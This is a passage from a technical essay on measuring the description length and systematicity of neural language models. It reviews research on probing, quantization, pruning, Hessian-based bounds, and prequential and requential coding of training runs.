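Grammar makes a better test, because a probe can be trained on one kind of error and tested on another. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used a very simple probe on 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion weights. It subtracts the average activation for ungrammatical sentences from the average for grammatical ones and classifies new sentences by where their activations fall along the direction between the two averages. After training on one collection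 of sentences, the probe beat probes trained on shuffled labels by at least 5 percentage points on between 13.4% and 94.0% of 67 test sets, depending on the model.

Li and Kim also trained probes on one set of grammatical contrasts and tested them on others. Model size accounted for 59% of the variation in success at the end of the sentence. Leaving out tests on the same type of contrast lowered the success rate by only about 2 points on average. The larger models therefore seem to use a shared signal for many kinds of error, which is close to what systematicity requires. But the signal is fairly weak. Even in the five models where it was strongest, successful probes were right about two-thirds of the time on English sentences.

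Two other results show that readability doesn't always rise steadily with size. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models a list that paired names with tasks, followed by distracting text, and then asked for one name's task. At the end of training, probes on the Pythia models with 160 and 410 million weights did little or no better than picking at random from the list. Probes on the models with 1 billion weights or more were right 65 to 71% of the time, with little difference between sizes. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could read facts about a word's characters from the word's own tokens about equally well at every size. Only a second signal, which appears where the model is about to answer a question about the characters, grew with size.

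### The choice of labels and probe

A researcher has to choose the labels, and a short code for one property shows little about the rest of the network. Suppose the table of 10,000 sums stores its answers in binary. The last digit of each answer shows whether it is even, so a tiny probe can read this property perfectly and the length of the label code is close to zero, but the table still stores each sum separately. Conversely, a probe for even answers might find little in Freeborn's network for addition modulo 113, even though a few wave frequencies describe that network well.

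Code length also depends on what the probe can compute. If a label is 1 exactly when two features differ, no linear probe can predict it from those features, but a small nonlinear probe can. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses encryption as an example. Encrypting a text leaves its information about a label unchanged in Shannon's sense, but a reader who can't decrypt it can no longer use that information. The usable information that X holds about Y, for a family of probes V, is

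I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V is the lowest average cost in bits that any probe in the family can reach, first without X and then with it.

Which probe gives the shorter online code could also depend on the amount of data. Wu and Wei compared a probe that reads one layer at the last token with one that reads every layer at every token. The simpler probe needed fewer labels to approach its best performance, but on Qwen2.5 the larger one overtook it when labels were plentiful.

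Models of different sizes are also hard to compare because larger models usually have more activations per token. A linear probe for 45 tags has about 46,000 weights if the representation has 1,024 dimensions and about 184,000 if it has 4,096. At a fixed number of bits per weight, the wider model's probe would take four times as many bits to describe. Variational codes can drop unneeded inputs, which reduces this penalty but may not remove it. But extra dimensions also give a probe more ways to separate the labels.

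Researchers have tried two ways to correct for this. Zhang and colleagues had their probes reduce every representation to 256 dimensions before classifying it. But the probe learns that reduction, so it still needs more weights for a wider model. Fixing the reduction before training the probe on any labels would match the probes more strictly. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues instead divided each code length by the code length for an untrained network of the same width, which largely cancels out the architecture's contribution.

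Word vectors can also serve as a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes conditional probing, in which one probe takes the word vectors as input and another takes both the word vectors and a deeper layer. The difference in their losses measures what the deeper layer adds. Probing the deeper layer alone can make that layer look worse than it is, because it may have lost some information about which word it represents while gaining information about the context.

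### Readable information that a model doesn't use

Representational systematicity also requires a system to use the parts of its representations. *Representation in large language models* separates two conditions: an internal state must carry information about something, and the system must be able to exploit that information. The paper presents probing as a simple test of both, but a probe's success directly shows only that the probe can exploit the information. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which probes found features that the models didn't use for their tasks.

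For example, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found that some methods for reducing gender bias made a model's outputs less biased while leaving gender as easy to read from its activations as before, or easier. The gap between what a probe can read and what the model outputs is smaller for grammar. In some of the larger models, Li and Kim's probe picked the grammatical sentence from a pair more often than the model's own probabilities did, by up to 7 percentage points. In small models, the probabilities were better by up to 13 points.

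The gap was much wider in the name-and-task experiment. At the end of training, the Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights got 272 of 400 questions wrong, and the probe read the correct task from its activations in 225 of those cases. Ravulapalli and Chadha use a small example to show that a model's scores can reveal the right answer even when the model answers wrongly. Suppose a model has to answer 0 or 1, always gives 0 a score of 0, and gives 1 a score of −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model always answers 0, but the score for 1 reveals the right answer. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that information about the answer was lost between the activations and the scores. When they trained one probe on the real model's final activations and another on its scores, they found no clear advantage for the activations on the questions that the fully trained model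 got wrong.

An intervention can test whether a model's later layers respond to the direction a probe finds, which the probe alone cannot show. Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the model's activations away from its own answer and towards the one the probe had read, then ran the remaining layers. This corrected 174 of 271 wrong answers, while a push of the same size in a random direction corrected 21, so the later layers do respond to the probe's direction.

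Even this doesn't prove that the model uses that direction without intervention. Much earlier in training, a push towards the correct answer fixed 239 of 298 errors, but a push towards the probe's answer fixed only 56. The later layers could respond to the signal well before the probe could reliably find the right answer. Another test is to erase the direction and see whether the model gets worse. If it doesn't, the property may be readable but unused, or the model may have a second copy of it elsewhere.

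## Pruning and quantizing networks of different sizes

The model code has to describe the whole network, while a label code covers one property at a time. Any complete description of the network gives an upper bound on the length of its shortest description. Engineers routinely look for shorter descriptions because they make models cheaper to run. Their main methods are pruning, which removes weights, and quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits.

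### Upper bounds on the model code

Quantization rounds every weight to one of a few allowed values. In the simplest version, these are evenly spaced, and the largest weight in each row of a weight matrix sets the spacing. If that weight is 0.42, the allowed values at 4 bits are the multiples of 0.06 from −0.42 to 0.42, so a weight of 0.20 becomes 0.18. At 3 bits, they are the multiples of 0.14 in the same range, and the same weight becomes 0.14. At 2 bits, only −0.42, 0 and 0.42 are left, and it becomes 0. The receiver also needs the step sizes, but if 128 weights share a 16-bit step size, this adds an eighth of a bit per weight.

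Pruning sets some weights to zero, usually small ones, and stores the others. The receiver then has to know which weights survived. If k of N weights survive at b bits each, then apart from a short decoding program,

L(M) ≤ k × b + log₂ C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k weights out of N. When half the weights survive, the second term comes to about one bit for each original weight. Pruning half of a billion 16-bit weights therefore shortens the code from 16 billion bits to 9 billion. With 4-bit weights, removing a tenth of them lengthens the code slightly, from 4 billion bits to 4.07 billion, because recording which ones are gone takes more bits than storing them did.

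Both bounds apply to the compressed network, which usually has a higher loss than the original, so a bound means little without that loss. A failed attempt at compression proves nothing about length, because a network that stops working when rounded to 3 bits per weight may still work at 3 bits with a better rounding method.

### Tolerance and length

Suppose a network with 7 billion weights works well at 4 bits per weight but fails at 3, while one with 70 billion works well at 3. The larger network tolerates more compression, but its description takes 210 billion bits, while the smaller network's takes 28 billion. To match the smaller network, the larger one would have to work at 0.4 bits per weight. Rounding alone can't achieve this, because even a weight with only two possible values takes 1 bit.

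Real models show the same contrast. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, cite results for two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 at 3 bits. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 73.7% to 59.2% for the version with 8 billion weights, but only from 79.0% to 77.0% for the one with 70 billion. The larger model's 3-bit description is still almost nine times as long as the smaller model's.

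For this reason, *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) compares models by total bits, the number of weights times the bits per weight. By this measure, a model with more weights doesn't always have a longer description. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) estimates the best precision for a model whose weights must fit in 8 gigabytes, or 64 billion bits, of memory. It was 2 bits per weight with evenly spaced values, and 1 bit with values chosen by clustering. Ignoring the parts that stay at 16 bits, that memory would hold 4 billion weights at 16 bits or 64 billion at 1 bit. So at a fixed length, a model can do better with many crude weights than with a few precise ones. However, these networks were trained with rounding, while most large models are trained at higher precision and rounded only afterwards.

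### Larger models lose less to rounding

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of rounding the weights on five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. They used GPTQ, a method that runs sample text through the model and rounds the weights so that each layer's output stays close to the original. They counted only accuracy above chance. On a test with four options, for example, a model that falls from 65% to 55% keeps 30 of its 40 points above chance, or 75%.

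| Weights | Kept at 4 bits | Kept at 3 bits | Kept at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 70.8% | 30.6% | 6.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 80.7% | 44.2% | 3.6% |
| 4 billion | 95.4% | 72.4% | 2.5% |
| 8 billion | 95.9% | 81.2% | 2.2% |
| 14 billion | 98.1% | 87.9% | 8.4% |

At 8 bits per weight, every model kept essentially all of its accuracy. Of the widths tested, the smallest that kept at least 95% of a model's accuracy was 8 bits for the two smallest models and 4 bits for the others. At those widths, the description is 4.8 billion bits long for the smallest model and 56 billion for the largest. The largest model has 23 times as many weights as the smallest but needs half as many bits for each, so its description is about twelve times as long.

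Rounding a network's weights doesn't seem to erase separately stored facts while sparing general rules, so it probably isn't a useful test of systematicity. At 3 bits, the smallest model kept 16% of its above-chance accuracy on knowledge tests and 21% on reasoning tests, while the largest kept 84% and 86%. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) even finds that, for a fixed amount of memory, 4 bits per weight is generally best for knowledge-heavy tasks, while mathematical reasoning needs 8 or 16.

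Zhou and colleagues also traced how rounding errors build up inside the models. If R is the error entering a layer, relative to the strength of the signal, the error leaving it is roughly

G × R + Q,

where Q is the new error from rounding that layer's weights and G is the factor by which the layer magnifies or shrinks the old error. Small differences in G add up. Suppose each of 20 layers adds an error of 1%. If G is 1.1, the final error is 57%, but if G is 0.9, it is only 9%. The smaller Qwen3 models magnified errors throughout their middle layers, whereas the larger ones mostly passed them on unchanged or shrank them a little. Larger models also tended to add less new error at each layer.

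### The argument from the Hessian

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a more theoretical explanation, which uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian's eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values in different directions.

Rounding moves the weights from w to ŵ. If the rounding is as likely to go up as down, its first-order effects average out, and the increase in loss is roughly

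(ŵ − w)ᵀ H (ŵ − w),

where H is the Hessian. A network whose loss is flat in most directions can therefore absorb large rounding errors. The argument then mixes the weights with a random rotation, so that no single weight needs an unusually wide range of values, and rounds them one at a time, adjusting each to make up for earlier errors. For an acceptable loss increase of Q, the number of bits needed per weight is then at most about

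b = log₂ [ T / √(N × Q) ],

plus a term that grows very slowly with the number of weights N. T is the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues.

The number of bits per weight, b, falls with network size only if T grows more slowly than the square root of N. If T grows as Nᵖ, each doubling of N changes b by p − ½ bits. When the typical eigenvalue stays the same size, T is proportional to N, and each doubling increases b by half a bit. If T grows as N^0.3, each doubling reduces b by 0.2 bits.

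The evidence for such slow growth is thin. Finzi and colleagues estimated the eigenvalues of a 70-million-weight Pythia model (from a family of open models trained on the same data) using different fractions of its data. Most eigenvalues were close to zero, and they concluded that T grows more slowly than N. But growth as N^0.7 would also be slower than N, and larger networks would then need more bits per weight. Eigenvalues from one size of network aren't enough to determine the rate. The method also assumes that no eigenvalue is negative, but some of the real network's were, so they shifted all the eigenvalues upwards. They acknowledge that the rounding scheme would take too much computation to use in practice, and that they can't explain why the eigenvalues fall off so quickly.

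They also have more direct evidence. When they rounded compute-optimal Pythia checkpoints to 4 bits with GPTQ, the increase in loss got smaller as the models grew. The largest model, with 12 billion weights, failed to quantize properly, and they left it out.

Even the most favourable version of the Hessian argument doesn't imply that larger networks have shorter descriptions. If T stopped growing, each doubling would save half a bit per weight. A network that went from 4 bits to 3.5 while doubling its weights would still have a code 75% longer. Doubling would shorten the code only if the network started below 1 bit per weight. Finzi and colleagues don't need the code to get shorter overall. They want to explain why larger models do almost as well on new text as on their training text, and for that the model's description only has to get shorter relative to the amount of training data.

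*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) argues that for neural networks, curvature matters less than redundancy. In its coding scheme, a solution's length is the negative logarithm of the fraction of all weight settings that give nearly the same predictions. A solution that occupies a millionth of the space takes about 20 bits. With n data points, the length grows roughly as λ × log₂ n, where λ, the learning coefficient, is lower when more changes to the weights don't affect the predictions. Suppose two weights affect the output only through their sum. One can rise while the other falls by the same amount, so λ is ½ for the pair instead of 1, and with a million data points they take about 10 bits instead of 20.

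The proof assumes that some setting of the weights matches the source of the data exactly, which is unlikely for real text. But in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, Urdshals and colleagues found that higher estimates of λ generally went with lower compressibility. For quantization, the relation was nearly linear over much of training. This is good evidence that compressibility tracks how much information a network has stored about its data. Like epiplexity, though, compressibility doesn't distinguish a reusable rule from a list of facts that takes the same number of bits.

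### Two studies from late 2026

In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) quantized 14 models with 270 million to 32 billion weights. They measured how much the loss rose on reference answers to mathematics, programming and general questions, in nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). At 6 or 8 bits, the loss hardly changed. At 4 bits, it generally rose more for small models. In Google's Gemma-3 series, the loss on mathematics rose by 1.99 nats for the smallest model and 0.33 for the one with 27 billion weights. But it rose by 1.58 nats for Muse, which has 30 billion weights, nearly three times as much as for the smallest Qwen3.

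At 3 bits, 12 of the 14 models collapsed, with losses rising by 6 to 28 nats. For comparison, guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. The two OLMo-3 models were the exceptions; the loss of the larger one rose by 0.4 to 1.2 nats.

The collapse is partly due to the rounding method. Cheng and colleagues used simple rounding with one step size per row, and at 3 bits the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 lost 9.3 nats on mathematics. When Zhou and colleagues rounded the same model to 3 bits with GPTQ, it kept 88% of its above-chance accuracy. An upper bound on description length should use the GPTQ result because it is the better of the two.

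Pruning gave a less regular pattern. Removing the smallest 30% of the weights raised the mathematics loss of Gemma-3 with 12 billion weights by 0.68 nats, but that of the version with 27 billion by 4.04. The model family mattered more than size. The same pruning raised the loss of OLMo-3 with 32 billion weights by only 0.01 nats, and removing 70% of its weights raised its loss by at most 0.63 nats on any of the three kinds of task. Cheng and colleagues don't know which feature of OLMo-3's data or training explains this. The pruning method also made a large difference. Removing the smallest 70% of the weights of Gemma-3 with 4 billion weights raised its mathematics loss by 20.6 nats, but removing the same share with Wanda, which also considers how active each weight's input is, raised it by 2.1.

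Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about size in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. In their test sentences, Mary and John went to the store and John gave a drink to someone, and the model has to supply "Mary". Certain attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, find the right name and raise its score. Gupta and colleagues disabled these retrieval heads until the heads' direct contribution to the gap between the two names' scores had fallen by 0.5, then measured how much of that loss reached the output.

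In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the rest of the network made up for the whole reduction, and the gap ended slightly larger than before. In the model with 12 billion weights, 0.38 of the 0.5 reduction remained. Part of the difference comes from other heads that normally lower the score of the name the model is about to give, and do this less when the retrieval heads weaken. Their suppression was equal to about 25% of the final gap in the small model but only about 5% in the large one, so weakening it could restore more in the small model.

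Rounding only the retrieval heads to 4 bits had a similar effect. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 0.55 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.91 in the largest, with some variation in between, and from 0.41 to 0.98 in Meta's OPT models. When Gupta and colleagues pruned half of the heads at random, there was no clear trend with size. Larger networks repaired less of the damage only when the chosen sets included many of the best retrieval heads.

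The measurements are compatible because Cheng and colleagues rounded the whole network and recorded the total harm, while Gupta and colleagues set the damage to a fixed level and recorded the share that got through. The total harm depends on both the initial damage and that share. For example, if rounding does damage of 1.0 in a small model and 0.3 in a large one, and 55% gets through in the first and 91% in the second, the harm is 0.55 and 0.27. The larger model suffers less even though it repairs a smaller share of the damage. In two of the middle-sized Pythia models, rounding 40 retrieval heads in one and 170 in the other did less than the intended 0.5 of damage.

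At 4 bits, the results for whole models contradict the claim in the subtitle of *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* that compression hurts language models more as they scale. The study covers one task and one kind of circuit, and it left the suppressing heads intact. It does show that a small model's output can stay stable even when the components that perform the task are seriously damaged.

### Longer training and higher precision

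Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, quantized more than 1,500 checkpoints, mostly to find out how training length matters. For Pythia models, the increase in loss in nats roughly followed

0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × b^5.50),

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights and b the bits per weight. Ten times the training multiplies the damage by 3.4, while ten times the weights cuts it by about 40%. Going from 4 bits to 3 makes it almost five times as large.

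This formula predicts about twice the damage when weights and tokens both increase tenfold. Finzi and colleagues, however, directly measured less damage in larger compute-optimal models, even though both teams applied GPTQ to Pythia. The direct measurements are better evidence for the sizes they cover.

Training length may not be the cause either. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, followed open models with up to 32 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. They found that damage depended strongly on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the damage from 4-bit rounding rose early in training, stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant, and jumped when the developers lowered the rate at the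 end.

In their own experiments, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a network with 160 million weights for different lengths of time, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run. The damage was about the same after 12 billion tokens of training as after 100 billion. In a smaller network, it still increased somewhat with longer training. The curvature of the loss rose along with the damage, which fits the Hessian argument. This may also explain why the largest Pythia model failed for Finzi and colleagues, since their checkpoint of that model was the only one from the end of training, when the learning rate was lowest.

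Lowering the learning rate also improves prediction, so in this last phase the same network becomes both more capable and harder to compress. Training choices can affect compressibility without affecting the loss. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that, among networks with similar losses, those trained with higher learning rates or stronger weight decay lost less performance when their weights were rounded.

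The formulas fitted by Ouyang and colleagues allow a rough comparison of networks at equal loss. By their formula for unrounded models, a network with 12 billion weights needs only about 18 billion tokens to reach the loss that one with 1 billion weights reaches after 200 billion tokens. If rounding may add at most 0.066 nats to each network's loss, the smaller network needs 4 bits per weight and the larger one about 2.9. The totals are 4 billion bits for the smaller network and 34 billion for the larger, so the larger network's greater tolerance of rounding offsets only a small part of its extra size. The comparison favours the larger network, because its early checkpoint still has a high learning rate. However, these totals are upper bounds from one method, and codes whose length doesn't grow with the number of weights could reverse the order.

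### Unused capacity

Ouyang and colleagues take tolerance of rounding as a sign that a network is undertrained and doesn't yet use the finer digits of its weights. By their formula, a network with 70 billion weights could train on 17 trillion tokens before 4-bit rounding raised its loss by 0.2 nats, and one with 405 billion could train on nearly 50 trillion. Larger models would then be easier to compress because training has used less of their capacity. The evidence on learning rates casts doubt on the exact numbers, but it gives no reason to think that tolerance of rounding reflects reusable rules.

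The table of 10,000 sums shows that tolerance to pruning and quantization can be misleading. Storing each sum as a 16-bit number takes 160,000 bits, but no sum is above 198, so 8 bits per entry are enough and half of the bits can be removed without causing errors. If the table contains ten copies of every entry, pruning can remove 90% of them, but the table still has a separate entry for every sum. The fifty-character addition program may stop working if it loses one character, so a test of tolerance would rank the table above the program.

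The retrieval experiments suggest that something similar happens in real networks. In the four smaller Pythia models, the score gap between the names rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls, while in the two largest it peaks at the output. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the smaller models rely on later suppression to correct the overshoot, while the larger ones form the answer more directly. If so, the smaller models withstand damage to their retrieval heads partly because they form the answer less directly.

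## Distillation and codes for the training run

Quantization and pruning describe a network by its weights, so the description gets longer as weights are added, even if they hold little information. Suppose a developer generates a billion random weights from a known seed and trains the network on ten sentences of 20 tokens each. Storing the result at 4 bits per weight takes 4 billion bits. But anyone with the training program can rebuild the network exactly from the seed and the 200 tokens, and the tokens take only about 3,100 bits at 15.6 bits each.

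A code for the training run describes a network by the data it learned from. The length of this code doesn't depend directly on the number of weights, so it could show that a large network holds less information than a small one. The training program is part of the description language, so code lengths can be compared fairly only between networks with similar training programs.

The shortest codes of this kind use distillation, in which one network, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use distillation to make small models that imitate large ones. In hard distillation, the student trains only on text that the teacher generates, not on the teacher's probabilities. Any text will do if it is typical of the teacher. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) use this freedom to choose the text to shorten the description of the student.

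### The area under the loss curve

The prequential code is an older way to describe a training run. It leaves Bob with both the training data and the trained network, but Alice has to send every detail of the data, including details that no network could predict. These keep adding bits after the network has stopped learning. For example, a network with 100 million weights takes 3.2 billion bits to store at 32 bits per weight. A prequential code for 2 billion training tokens is longer than that if the loss averages more than 1.6 bits per token.

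*Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks* (2020) tries to remove the data from this total by subtraction. If ℓᵢ is the loss on item i just before the network trains on it, and ℓ*ᵢ is the final network's loss on the same item, the estimated model code length is

Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − ℓ*ᵢ).

This is roughly the area between the loss curve and its final level. In the earlier example, with losses of 8, 5, 3 and 2 bits, Alice sends 18 bits in total. Encoding the same data with the final network takes 8 bits, so the difference is 10 bits.

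However, the subtraction doesn't produce a 10-bit message. If Alice left out 8 of the 18 bits, Bob couldn't recover the data he needs to train the network.

The estimate can also be too low. It relies on a subtraction rule: the shortest description of a network is about as long as the shortest description of the network and data together, minus the shortest description of the data given the network. Suppose these two lengths are really 100 and 60 bits, so the network takes 40. A researcher can measure only upper bounds on them, perhaps 110 and 90, which would give an estimate of 20. Finzi and colleagues, in their work on epiplexity, add that the rule fails for programs with a time limit, so even a correct estimate might be the length of a program too slow to use.

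Across four groups of datasets, the estimate was typically several times larger than the length of a valid code, but the two correlated well, especially within each group. The estimate is a convenient rough guide because it needs only the loss curve from an ordinary training run.

### A theorem about regret

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues gave the subtraction a firmer basis. For the training labels, the subtraction gives the average regret, and they prove that, under one condition, this regret is at least as long as a particular description of the trained weights.

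This description depends on how often training produces each network when the inputs are fixed and the labels vary as they would in new samples of data. If training produces a certain network one time in eight, specifying it takes 3 bits.

For example, suppose ten images are labeled by coin toss, giving 1,024 possible label sequences. Suppose also that training always produces one of eight networks, each for 128 of the sequences. Specifying the network then takes 3 bits. Alice needs at least 10 bits on average to send the ten labels, whatever code she uses. If encoding those labels with the final network takes at most 7 bits, the regret is at least 10 − 7 = 3 bits on average.

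The 7 bits come from the theorem's condition. Someone who knew only the inputs and the final network could narrow the labels down to 128 sequences, and so would give the right one a probability of 1/128. The condition requires the network itself to give the training labels at least that probability. In general, with inputs X, labels Y and trained weights θ, the theorem implies that

E[regret] ≥ H(θ|X) − H(θ|X, Y).

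H(θ|X) is the average number of bits needed to specify the weights to someone who already has the inputs. The subtracted term removes bits that only record chance events in training, such as the order of the examples, and is zero if training has no randomness.

The condition fails when a network fits its training labels badly, and it can fail when the weights almost completely identify those labels. Nobody can calculate how often training would produce each possible network, so Yang and colleagues can't check the condition directly, and nobody could write out the description whose length the theorem bounds.

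They therefore tested whether the regret predicts how well networks generalize. They trained 540 image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 classes. The networks differed in depth, batch size, weight decay and other settings. The generalization gap is the difference between a network's performance on training pictures and on new ones. On CIFAR-10, the regret's correlation with this gap was 0.92, whether they measured the gap by loss or by errors. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08. The regret's correlations on CIFAR-100 were also above 0.9, but three badly underfitted CIFAR-100 networks had negative regret, which can't be an upper bound on any description length.

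Some of this correlation is built into the measure. Alice encodes each block of labels before the network trains on it, so the prequential length measures how well the network does on pictures it hasn't seen. The regret compares this with performance on the training pictures, and the generalization gap makes much the same comparison at the end of training. A small gap also doesn't show that a network is capable, since a network that always guesses evenly has no gap and no regret.

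### Bits that help with new examples

The regret includes whatever a network has memorized about its training labels. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* defines a similar measure that leaves this out by using the final network's loss on new examples:

EDL = L_preq − n × L_test,

where n is the number of training labels and L_test is the average loss on new ones. Suppose that Alice sends 1,000 labels in 700 bits, and that the final network needs 0.1 bits per training label but 0.4 bits per new label. The regret is 700 − 100 = 600 bits, and the excess description length is 700 − 400 = 300. The other 300 bits are the generalization gap of 0.3 bits multiplied by 1,000 labels.

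Regret and excess description length differ most clearly when the labels are random. If a network memorizes 50,000 random labels from ten classes, the regret is about 166,000 bits, but the excess description length is close to zero because nothing the network has memorized helps it predict new labels.

The measure comes from research on fine-tuning, where it helps researchers tell whether training has taught a model a new ability or brought out one it already had. It isn't a code for the network, since Alice still has to send all 700 bits. It also depends on the training algorithm. For example, a high learning rate might lower the final loss but worsen the network's early predictions, which lengthens the prequential code.

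A positive excess description length doesn't imply that a network has learned rules. Knowing a politician's name helps with every new article that mentions her, so the measure includes this knowledge along with grammar. The measure also weights each piece of knowledge by how often it is useful. A rule that saves 1 bit on one new example in a hundred reduces the average loss by only 0.01 bits, however many different cases the rule covers.

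### Requential coding

Requential coding, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in July 2026, does produce a valid code for a trained network. Alice has a teacher and a student. Bob has an identical copy of the untrained student, the training program and the same source of pseudorandom numbers, but no teacher and no real data. They repeat the following steps until the student is trained:

1. The student's probabilities and the shared random numbers determine a numbered list of candidate batches of text. Alice and Bob can each generate the same list.
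2. Alice uses the teacher to select one candidate, with a rule that makes her selections follow the teacher's probabilities.
3. She sends Bob the number of that candidate.
4. Bob generates the candidate, and both train their copies of the student on it.

Rejection sampling is a simple way to make the selection. Suppose each batch is a single letter, and the student gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Alice goes down the list and accepts every A but only one B in nine, so 90% of the letters she accepts are As, which matches the teacher's distribution. She goes through an average of 1.8 candidates for each letter she accepts, so the numbers she sends are small.

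With a better selection method, the average cost is close to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's distribution Q and the student's distribution P:

KL(Q‖P) = Σₓ Q(x) log₂ [Q(x)/P(x)].

In the example, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or 0.53 bits per letter. Once the student learns to give A a probability of 0.85, the divergence falls to 0.016 bits. Sending one of the teacher's letters exactly, as a prequential code would, still takes 0.48 bits. If the student matches the teacher perfectly, Alice can always select the first candidate, and the divergence is zero. An exact code would still need 0.47 bits per letter to record which letters came up.

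Each message also has an overhead of up to 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits. This overhead would be far too large for single letters, but it is negligible for the batches of more than 100,000 tokens that Qiu and colleagues used.

The teacher has to stay close to the student, because every difference between them adds bits to the code, but it also has to be good enough to teach the student something. Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with the same architecture as the student and trained it on real data. They averaged its weights over recent steps to remove noise that the student would otherwise have to copy. They also occasionally reset the teacher to the student's weights and trained it on real data until it regained its earlier loss. This gave an equally good teacher that was usually closer to the student. The reset and retraining added nothing to the code because the student didn't train during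 that time.

Alice could not finish her part in practice, because she would have to search through about 2ᴷᴸ candidates for each batch. A divergence of 1,000 bits would require more candidates than any computer could generate. Qiu and colleagues therefore sampled text directly from the teacher and added up the divergences, which took about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. They also proved that the actual messages would have a total length close to this sum. For a network with 100 million weights, they estimated that the two would differ by less than 1% with 99% probability. The sum is therefore an upper bound on the student's description length.

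The experiments used networks with 100 million weights, trained on 2 billion tokens of web text, individual characters of text, or pixels of small images. The method needed 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential code. For all three kinds of data, its code took less than 4 bits per weight, so it was shorter than 4-bit quantization would give even if rounding the weights did not make the network worse. The code was also shorter than the estimate from the loss curve.

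The code's length also reflects structure in the data rather than noise. Over 5 billion tokens, networks trained on random or simply repeating strings had very short codes. Networks trained on images had longer codes, and those trained on text had the longest.

### Larger networks at equal loss

Qiu and colleagues then compared networks of different sizes at the same loss. The result of this comparison does not follow from any definition. For characters and images, the networks had 1.7 million to 247 million weights and trained on 5 billion tokens. For web text, they had up to a billion weights and trained on 20 billion tokens. The shared loss in each comparison was the final loss of the smallest network.

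The code needed to reach that loss got shorter as the number of weights grew about a hundredfold. For the largest networks, the code took well under 1 bit per weight, less than rounding alone can achieve.

The codes get shorter because larger networks learn more from each example. Suppose a small network needs 5 billion tokens to reach a certain loss, and its code uses an average of 0.02 bits per token, or 100 million bits in total. If a larger network reaches the same loss after 1 billion tokens at 0.03 bits each, its code takes only 30 million bits.

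This is the most direct evidence that larger networks are simpler at equal loss, but it consists of upper bounds, and a better code could in principle reverse the order. Part of the larger networks' advantage also comes from computation. To decode the message, Bob has to generate text with the student and train it, and both steps take more computation for a larger student. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that extra computation might shorten the codes for small networks too.

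For example, Bob could rebuild the large network from its short code, generate text with it using a known random seed, and train a small network on that text. The instructions for the last two steps would add very few bits, so if the small network reached the same loss, its description would be barely longer than the large network's. The measured difference between the two sizes would then reflect how Bob had decoded the small network, not how much it had learned.

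An ensemble test raises a different doubt about what the short codes show. Qiu and colleagues trained groups of one, two, four or eight networks with 77 million weights each and averaged each group's predictions. All members of a group learned from the same teacher and text but started from different random weights. The code needed to match a single network's final loss got shorter as members were added, because averaging cancels some of their individual errors.

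An ensemble of eight networks isn't obviously more systematic than one network. Each member could store the same facts in its own way, with no shared parts. The ensemble's shorter code shows that averaging makes learning more efficient, but not that the knowledge is better organized. A single larger network could also have a shorter code just because it learns more efficiently.

### Longer descriptions with fewer bits per weight

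Developers usually keep training a large network after it reaches a small one's loss. In compute-optimal training, the larger network also gets more data, so it ends with a lower loss.

An earlier paper by Finzi and colleagues, on generalization in compute-optimal models, shows how fast the information should grow. Suppose that after k tokens, the part of the loss that training can still remove is B × k^(−β). The area between the loss curve and its final level after D tokens is then about

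B × [β/(1 − β)] × D^(1−β).

Because the exponent 1 − β is less than one, the information in the network grows more slowly than the training data. With β = 0.37, ten times as much data gives 4.3 times as much information. When Finzi and colleagues applied the estimate to the actual loss curves of Pythia models, they found that the information grows as about 600,000 × N^0.5 bits, where N is the number of weights, with an uncertainty of 0.1 in the exponent.

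At 20 training tokens per weight, their formula gives the following lengths:

| Weights | Total bits | Bits per weight | Bits per training token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 6 billion | 60 | 3.0 |
| 1 billion | 19 billion | 19 | 0.95 |
| 10 billion | 60 billion | 6 | 0.3 |

When the weights and data both grow tenfold, the description grows only about threefold, so it becomes shorter relative to both. The absolute lengths are less credible than this trend. For smaller networks, the estimate reaches 60 bits per weight, which is more than a weight stored in 32 bits can hold, and it doesn't drop below 4 bits per weight until a network has more than 20 billion weights.

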